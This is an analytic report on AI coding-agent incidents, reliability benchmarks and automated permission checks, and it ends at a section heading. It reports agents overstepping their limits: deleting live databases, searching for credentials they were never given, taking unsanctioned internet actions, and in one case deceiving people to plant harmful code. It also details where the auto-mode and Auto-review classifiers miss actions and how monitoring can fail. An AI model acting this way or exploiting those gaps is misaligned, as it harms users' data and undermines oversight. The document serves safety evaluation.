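If an agent tries to delete something important in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and has the access to succeed in 5% of those cases, it will cause such a deletion once in every 200,000 sessions on average. Halving either factor halves the rate, and removing the access brings it to zero, however bad the agent's judgement is.

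The claim that any script could have done the same is about the second factor. A script with the same token would have succeeded if it had sent the same command, but a script written to manage web domains would never have sent it. An ordinary script would most likely have stopped with an error message when it hit a credential mismatch. The flexibility that is much of the reason for using an agent also made the destructive attempt possible.

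The two factors aren't independent either. The PocketOS agent searched for a token and found one that Crane had never given it. An agent that looks for other credentials when its own don't work increases its own access, so some of what looks like an access problem is a problem of judgement. The access argument is weaker for PocketOS than for Kiro, which reportedly received its operator's permissions directly, or for Replit, where the agent had access to the production database from the start.

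Those who blame the agent's access still have a strong argument. People also delete things by mistake, and Railway's dashboard guarded against this by delaying deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. Railway had not added the delay to the older route that the agent used, which deleted data immediately. It has since done so.

Replit also changed what its agent could reach by separating development databases from production ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". Replit, Amazon and Railway all tightened access or made deletions reversible, but this doesn't prove that access was the main cause. They may have chosen these fixes because a company can add a delay or a second database in days, while nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's judgement.

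Some limits on access also protect less than they appear to. Crane claims that Railway's tokens had no scope limits. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process did not make this option obvious. He describes no ordinary token limited to particular operations, such as editing domains. A token restricted to PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the production database. The 48-hour delay protects against such a deletion as well.

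If the agent's judgement caused the failure, its user had overestimated it and should have relied on it less, or tested it more, even for routine work. If the cause was the agent's access, the user may have judged the agent correctly but underestimated the damage it could do. Crane, who told ABC News "I thought we were protected," had trusted the token, the backups and the written rules as well as the agent.

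That second explanation doesn't justify Crane's reliance on the agent. How much a user should rely on an agent depends partly on its permissions, and Crane was mistaken about those. During a routine staging task, the agent could access a key to the live database.

Lemkin misjudged both what the agent could access and how reliably it would follow instructions. He didn't know that his development and production databases were the same, which was largely Replit's fault. But he knew that the agent had been ignoring instructions, and he still relied on another instruction to protect his data. Too little is public about the Kiro incident to judge whether the engineers overestimated the agent, mistook its permissions, or assumed that the usual two-person sign-off applied.

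Developers could partly settle such disputes by rerunning the task many times in an isolated copy of the system, with the same obstacle and token in an unrelated file. If the agent deleted the volume in one run out of ten, Crane had badly misjudged it. If it did so in one run out of 100,000, his view of the agent was about right for a staging task, and his main mistake was leaving a token within its reach without knowing what the token could do.

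## Measuring reliability, and comparing it with users' trust, before harm occurs

Before an agent does any harm, a developer can learn a lot about it by giving it the same task several times and comparing the runs. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that call for browsing the web and working with files, and the researchers used 165 of its tasks. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, who can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

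They also disturbed some runs by rewording the instructions in five ways, injecting tool errors with a probability of 20%, and changing the names and formats of data. The agent rated its own confidence after each task, and a language model judged whether it had broken any rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. These runs yield twelve measures, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

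| Dimension | Measure | How the researchers compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over five runs of a task, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
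| Robustness | Tool errors | Success rate with injected errors, divided by the normal success rate |
| | Environment | The same ratio when names and formats change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
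| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) |

An agent's outcome consistency score for a task is 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent with a 60% success rate can score 1 overall if it always solves the same 60% of tasks, but scores far less if it has roughly a 60% chance of success on every task. The consistent agent is much easier to supervise, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it. But a consistent agent can still behave badly, for example by deleting the live database in all five runs.

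### Reliability rose less than capability

Over about two years of model releases, success rates rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's more structured tasks make it easier for agents to behave consistently.

The dimensions did not improve together. Newer models state their confidence more accurately on average, and they break far fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. Most models handle tool errors and changed formats well, but many do worse when someone rewords the instructions. Outcome consistency stayed low in all 15 models, so an agent that can solve a task often fails on some attempts.

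Discrimination probably matters most for someone who wants to supervise less. If it is good, a user can let the agent finish the tasks it is confident about and check the rest. Good calibration isn't enough for this, because an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from its confidence which tasks to check. On GAIA, discrimination has not noticeably improved, and in some of the most recent models it got worse.

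Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models can solve a task in more ways. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a weak model's score falls from 0.64 to 0 if its success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%.

One objection is that measuring reliability separately is redundant, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. The researchers accept this for a perfect agent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. A more serious problem is that the tests cover only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Products such as Claude Code use different scaffolds and could score quite differently.

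The tests are also too small to rule out rare failures. On τ-bench, each model has 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if an agent broke no rule in any of them, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the 3/n rule. The severity scale stops at 1, so a wrong refund rated "high" counts as much as the loss of every customer record.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects target requirements such as security, privacy and performance. They also find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Rabanser and colleagues point out that Replit's agent was judged capable in internal assessments before it deleted Lemkin's database.

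### What a 90% success rate means over several runs

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of completing eight independent runs without a failure (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of runs. Over 50 runs, the chance of having no failures is about 0.5% for the 90% agent and about 60% for a 99% agent.

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For eight independent runs that each have a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is practically 100% while pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but pass^k is the relevant measure for someone who leaves the agent unsupervised.

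However, the runs may not be independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit publishes its tests of AI models, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. If a user picks eight different tasks at random, each agent has a 43% chance of succeeding at all of them. If the user instead picks one task at random and repeats it eight times, the first agent still has a 43% chance of succeeding every time, but the second has a 90% chance. A user who has given the second agent the same weekly chore for two months has probably never seen it fail, even though it will fail at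 one new task in ten.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works autonomously. A user who stops reviewing changes and turns on auto-approve lets the agent work autonomously, even though it is no more reliable than before.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take human experts. It times experts on software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

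Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon in February 2026 was 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, which is about fourteen times shorter. In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were only about five times shorter than the 50% ones. A correction described by METR (2026) has since cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the true gap for Opus 4.6 may be somewhat smaller.

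Even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the two February figures imply a 90% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds. The 99% figure is far outside the range where the curve is trustworthy. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

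According to METR, a 14-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can be left alone. Agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people do. The test tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

The horizon estimates are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. METR now considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

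*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, argues that the 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because METR's model does not account for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If so, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 would be about six minutes. All of these figures also count every failure the same, whether the agent gave up without doing damage or broke something.

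### How often agents exceeded their scope in a British test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally obtained a more direct measurement of harmful behaviour. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network and let them work on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

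In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, so the serious attempts were near misses. It adds that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

The rate differed sharply between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%, and the upper limit for the other five together would be about 7% by the 3/n rule. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

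The conditions were also unusual, for four reasons:

- AISI had deliberately opened internet access so that agents could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.
- In some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

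Some agents exceeded their scope even when they had the instructions they needed, so the misconfigured prompts don't explain every case. AISI also can't tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents exceed their scope in ordinary use. Even the comparison between models would be unfair if Mythos 5 received most of the misconfigured prompts. Repeating the challenge on a simulated internet, changing one condition at a time, would show which conditions matter.

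The institute itself also trusted models too much. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive people. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The earliest actions therefore went undetected for up to three days. Real-time monitoring of the runs could have flagged them sooner, and AISI is now introducing it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

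### Comparing the evidence with a person's trust

All of these tests measure the agent, but finding misplaced trust also requires measuring how much a person relies on it. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues published a test of their CRiDiT software, which tries to measure both at once while the person is working. In the test, fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps.

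The system's trustworthiness score started at 0.925, which was the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A researcher then planted faults in some answers and corrected others without the participants' knowledge. The researcher rated how serious each event was, and the software combined the ratings into a new score.

The person's trust score started from a questionnaire. After that, it depended mostly on whether they accepted each answer (about 85% of the weight) and partly on their own ratings. The software displayed a warning if the two scores differed by more than a threshold, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.08 depending on the type of task.

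In one legal session, a participant's trust score had reached 0.876 when a planted fault lowered the system's score to 0.492, leaving a gap of 0.384 between them. At the next step the participant's score fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to 0.158. Part of the original gap arose only because the software lowers the system's score before the participant has seen the faulty answer.

The participant's trust score did not change after 16 of the 25 planted faults. The standard warning to verify the output carefully left the score unchanged on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where it appeared alone. These numbers are small, and Ding and colleagues present them as describing their software, not users in general.

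Correcting the answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust by raising the system's score, so the participant didn't have to become more careful. This works for a draft contract, which can be corrected before anyone signs it, but not for an agent that has already deleted the data.

The study left several problems unresolved. The researcher assigned the evidence about the system by hand, so it's unknown whether the software could detect real faults. The researcher also chose when to intervene, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of an intervention from whatever prompted it. The MMLU score was so high that all 15 sessions began in a state of supposed under-trust, before any user input. The software triggered least often in the legal scenario, which the researchers had meant to be the most sensitive. A gap between the two scores also does not show which one is wrong.

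Ding and colleagues propose starting from evidence about the type of task at hand, which repeated test runs could provide for an agent. But a single score would be too coarse for severe failures, so the comparison with users' trust would need a separate figure for them. If an agent's severe failure rate rose from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 1,000, its success rate would fall by less than 0.001, far below a threshold of 0.06.

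More simply, for each type of task, a company could use data it already has to compare the share of sessions on auto-approve with the agent's failure rate in repeated tests. If users auto-approve 80% of database migrations and the agent fails two out of five test migrations, their trust is probably misplaced, and the company can learn this before anyone loses data.

### Deciding which actions need a check

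Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. The paper proposes adjusting the strength of real-time detection to three factors: stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily someone could undo it), and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions).

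The table applies these factors to three sample actions. The ratings follow the partnership's examples, and the last column gives one reasonable response to them.

| Action | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report in a test environment, with fixed tools | Low | Reversible | Constrained | Review a sample of sessions afterwards |
| Email a meeting invitation to a customer, with a fixed calendar tool | Low | Irreversible | Constrained | Check the recipient and text automatically before sending |
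| Delete a storage volume, with an agent that chooses its own tools | High | Irreversible | Unconstrained | Block until a person approves, and watch earlier steps for unusual use of credentials |

The invitation shows why one factor isn't enough. Scheduling is low-stakes work, but nobody can unsend an email, and one wrong address could reveal a customer's plans to a stranger. A quick check before sending is worthwhile even though most errors would only be embarrassing.

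The factors are harder to apply when the user doesn't know what the agent can do. Partnership on AI counts work in a test environment as reversible, but the PocketOS agent's staging task became dangerous once the agent found a token that could delete live data. Rating the whole task at the start would have missed this danger, so the check has to rate each action by what its credentials allow.

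## People and an automatic check compared at stopping dangerous commands

In Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several plans since August 2026, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. When Anthropic announced the new default, it published a trial comparing auto mode with people.

### The planted-command trial

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

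The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 that the testers had stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check after auto mode. They stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

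The gap is far too large to be chance, but Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate, or how many harmless commands auto mode and the testers would each have stopped in the same sessions. Without it, the scores are hard to interpret, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the trial used. If the vendor reused a dozen of them, the 89% measures auto mode's judgement of only those dozen.

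Each tester saw only one planted command, so individual testers could differ widely from the 13.6% average. Everyone might stop about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might read every prompt and stop them all while the rest stop none. In the second case, auto mode would stop fewer dangerous commands than the careful testers do themselves.

### Why people approved the commands

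The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability. The trial partly supports this view, since testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

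But fatigue within a session accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept stopping 17% of the planted commands, they would have caught about 179, 36 more than they did, and approved the other 874. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the vendor placed the planted command at random, the late group may have contained more fast clickers.

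The rarity of dangerous commands probably matters more. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The volunteers knew what to look for, but nobody had told Anthropic's testers to expect dangerous commands, which may help explain why the testers missed 86% of them.

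The testers also had a coding task to finish. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise machines and found that they become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

In real work, approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. A prompt shows the command but not its effect, so a user who approves "python3 setup.py" also approves whatever the script contains.

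Other habits may carry over from ordinary work. Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers read an agent's approval requests less closely if they watch its output and interrupt it when needed, but they leave this for later studies to test.

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these.

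Conditions in Yan's study were easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions went too far. The study can't show how much each of these helped. Its unwanted actions were also milder than a destructive command, and some participants may have welcomed them. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

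*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each unnecessary prompt uses up attention that people will need for a dangerous one, so a check that prompts them five times a day can be safer than one that prompts them 500 times. Yan's study allows a small test of this. For a second group, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and passed on the other 10, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the difference between groups of 44 and 34 people could be due to chance.

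### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, and Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, gives the rules as of late November 2026. With some exceptions, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command.
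2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the working folder without further review, apart from certain protected files. Users can inspect and undo such edits with version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
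4. If this first answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the action does not run. Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

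Originally, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Now Claude skips only the blocked action and continues working, so this rule no longer stops an unattended agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of Claude's actions. It does not receive Claude's explanations, because they could sway it towards a bad decision, or the results of Claude's actions, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate scan warns Claude about such instructions before Claude reads them. The classifier therefore lacks some facts. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up that name or invented it.

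The classifier mostly checks whether the user has consented to an action. It is not enough for the action to relate to the user's goal, so a request to clean up some branches of a project does not authorise Claude to delete them all at once. The classifier also blocks Claude from searching for other credentials after a login fails. The PocketOS agent found its token through this kind of search.

If a user forbids something in the conversation, for example by writing "don't push", the classifier will block it even where its usual rules would allow it. But the instruction can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A formal deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode, is more reliable for a code freeze.

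### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic tested the original version on three sets of actions. The first was a sample of ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The second was a set of real cases in which Claude had been overeager, meaning it tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was a set of artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
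|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If the classifier used only its quick answer, it would block about one harmless action in twelve. The second stage removes about 95% of these false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions.

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, and leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

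In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Under the stricter standard in the newer documentation, an approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action.

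How often the check blocks something does not show how well it works. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if a typical session has 25 actions and auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, false alarms alone would cause a block in 9.5% of sessions. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

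Outside tests with harder cases gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that were deliberately vague about how much Claude was authorised to do. Auto mode missed 81% of the resulting actions that exceeded the authorised scope. Over a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command was unavailable, Claude often got the same effect by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions it did check, and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

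Ji and colleagues point out that their 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary requests are rarely as ambiguous as the ones they tested. They also tested an early version of auto mode, in or before April. Their result still shows that auto mode is much weaker when the user hasn't made the limits clear, which is also when the user needs it most.

A check that reads commands also can't detect harm hidden in the programs that the commands run. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command, such as one that updates a database, runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the classifier with their own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approving model what changed. With that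 system, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm.

The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so they didn't test quite the same system as the product. They were also promoting a rival system, which can restore files but can't take back an email or a payment, so it has to keep the command's network traffic from getting out during the trial run.

The 89% was measured on planted commands that were clearly dangerous from their text alone, which suits a check that reads text. These commands had also replaced the text of some other prompt, so they were probably unrelated to the tester's task. Overeager actions are harder for both people and classifiers to recognise because they usually look like a reasonable next step. Before the change of default, outside specialists also attacked auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened it against the weaknesses they found.

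### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. The main difference is that Codex works in a sandbox, and Auto-review only judges actions that would leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied 7. Codex then found a safer route in 4 cases and asked the user in the other 3. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

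OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, supplies the other details in the table.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it judges | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the working folder | Requests to leave the sandbox or use a tool that needs approval |
| What it sees | User's messages, project instructions, agent's actions | User's messages, agent's actions and their results, agent's visible messages |
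| Blocks in ordinary use | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.07% of all actions |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| When it stops deciding alone | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The miss rates don't show which check is better, because one comes from real cases and the other from artificial ones. Auto-review has more information, since it receives the results of earlier actions and can look things up, but those results can also expose it to hostile text. Neither check reads the agent's private reasoning.

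The sandbox gives Codex a protection that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In auto mode, a sandbox is optional. However, Auto-review doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox, where the agent may still delete a user's work.

OpenAI's main measure of false alarms also has a weakness. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which Trębacz and colleagues treat as a measure of usability. If OpenAI's staff approve commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous requests that users should have refused.

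### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use by having a model grade flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. On the 0-to-10 severity scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

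This comparison is more realistic than the trial, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two methods were equally safe. Suppose each method was used in a million sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode ones, including all those with serious harm, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged under each method.

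Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes infrastructure work themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. Some differences could favour manual approval instead, such as auto mode sessions possibly being longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm.

Manual approval in these sessions was also only partly manual, because about half of active command-line users had rules that let many commands run without being shown to them. The comparison is therefore between auto mode and what users actually did, which is the right comparison for choosing a default. It is not evidence that auto mode stops dangerous commands better than someone who reads every command.

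The change of default could provide better evidence. In August, manual approval stopped being the default for Pro, Max and Team sessions, but Enterprise sessions still started with it in late September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic could compare how much the rate of serious harm changed in each group over those weeks, counting all sessions in both. Users' own choices would distort the result much less because Anthropic set the dates.

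### Whether the check deserves the trust it invites

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reports that corporate developers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The company designed the trial, chose the dangerous commands and published the results in its announcement of the new default. No independent group appears to have repeated the trial.

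The testers were working in someone else's test environment, so they had little to lose. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The true figure for working developers could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match auto mode on these commands.

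Auto mode probably stops more of the obviously dangerous commands than most users would themselves. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison that, for the main risks the company is concerned about, auto mode is far safer than "the average human reviewer". That is a low standard, because the trial suggests that the average reviewer stops very little.

A better check can also lead people to give the agent longer runs, wider permissions or riskier tasks. In the trial, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. If users respond by giving the agent eight times as many chances to do something dangerous, about as many dangerous commands will get through as before. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure, but a user who gets it by default may never read that advice.

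Auto mode was first offered as an optional research preview on the Team plan. By late November, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on almost every plan. As a result, a new user may not know there is a decision to make about risk, one that people previously made when they chose to skip the prompts.

In Yan's study, a third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. Most of the rules told the assistant to ask for approval, and participants approved 67% of the requests to go beyond the task. Their rate of blocking these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action individually, yet they felt no less in control.

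### Planted failures as a test of trust

The trial's method may prove more useful than its result. A company that runs agents could occasionally show its developers a fake dangerous command that does nothing if they approve it. Real severe failures are too rare to show whether people would stop them, but a company can plant as many fake commands as it needs. With 100, it could estimate the share its developers approve to within about 10 percentage points.

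To measure misplaced trust, the company would also ask the developers beforehand how many of the planted commands they expect to stop. If they expect to stop 90% and stop only 14%, they are relying on a safeguard that mostly fails. Planting several commands per person over a period of months would show whether a few people catch nearly all of them, which Anthropic's trial could not show.

The fake commands must stay rare, because developers who see one every day will start looking for them and catch them more often than they would catch real ones. The fake commands should also vary in difficulty, and some should look like a sensible next step in the task. Developers may resent the deception, so the company should tell them that it runs such tests and avoid using the results to punish anyone.

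Auto mode needs repeated testing too, because a new classifier model or a new kind of task can change its miss rate. After every update, a company could test it on a fixed set of dangerous commands and similar-looking harmless ones, to measure how often it allows the dangerous ones and blocks the harmless ones. To test users who no longer see prompts, the company could plant a harmless but clearly unauthorised action in the record of a finished session and see whether anyone reports it.

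## OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents' sessions

Auto mode and Auto-review judge one action at a time. OpenAI also has a model read whole sessions of the coding agents its employees use. It described this review in March 2026, after running it for five months. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) calls these agents a particularly sensitive test case because they can access some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and sometimes try to alter the safeguards.

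### How the review worked in March 2026

The review covered OpenAI's standard internal deployments of coding agents. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, fell outside it.

The reviewing model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and their results. It therefore had much more information than Claude Code's auto mode does, although an agent's stated reasons can also mislead a monitor.

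Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the monitor checked it for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. It gave suspicious cases a category and a severity level, and alerted staff. OpenAI reserved the highest level for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues a hidden goal. Moderate alerts went to the teams handling safety oversight and security incidents. These reviewers saw only the conversations the monitor flagged, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

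A model may be a poor judge of closely related models, since it could share their blind spots or even conceal their misbehavior. An OpenAI researcher has responded that several monitors, including older models, read every session. Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

OpenAI acknowledged that a faster review would be more valuable for security, and said it could eventually lead to checks before an action runs.

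### Five months of results

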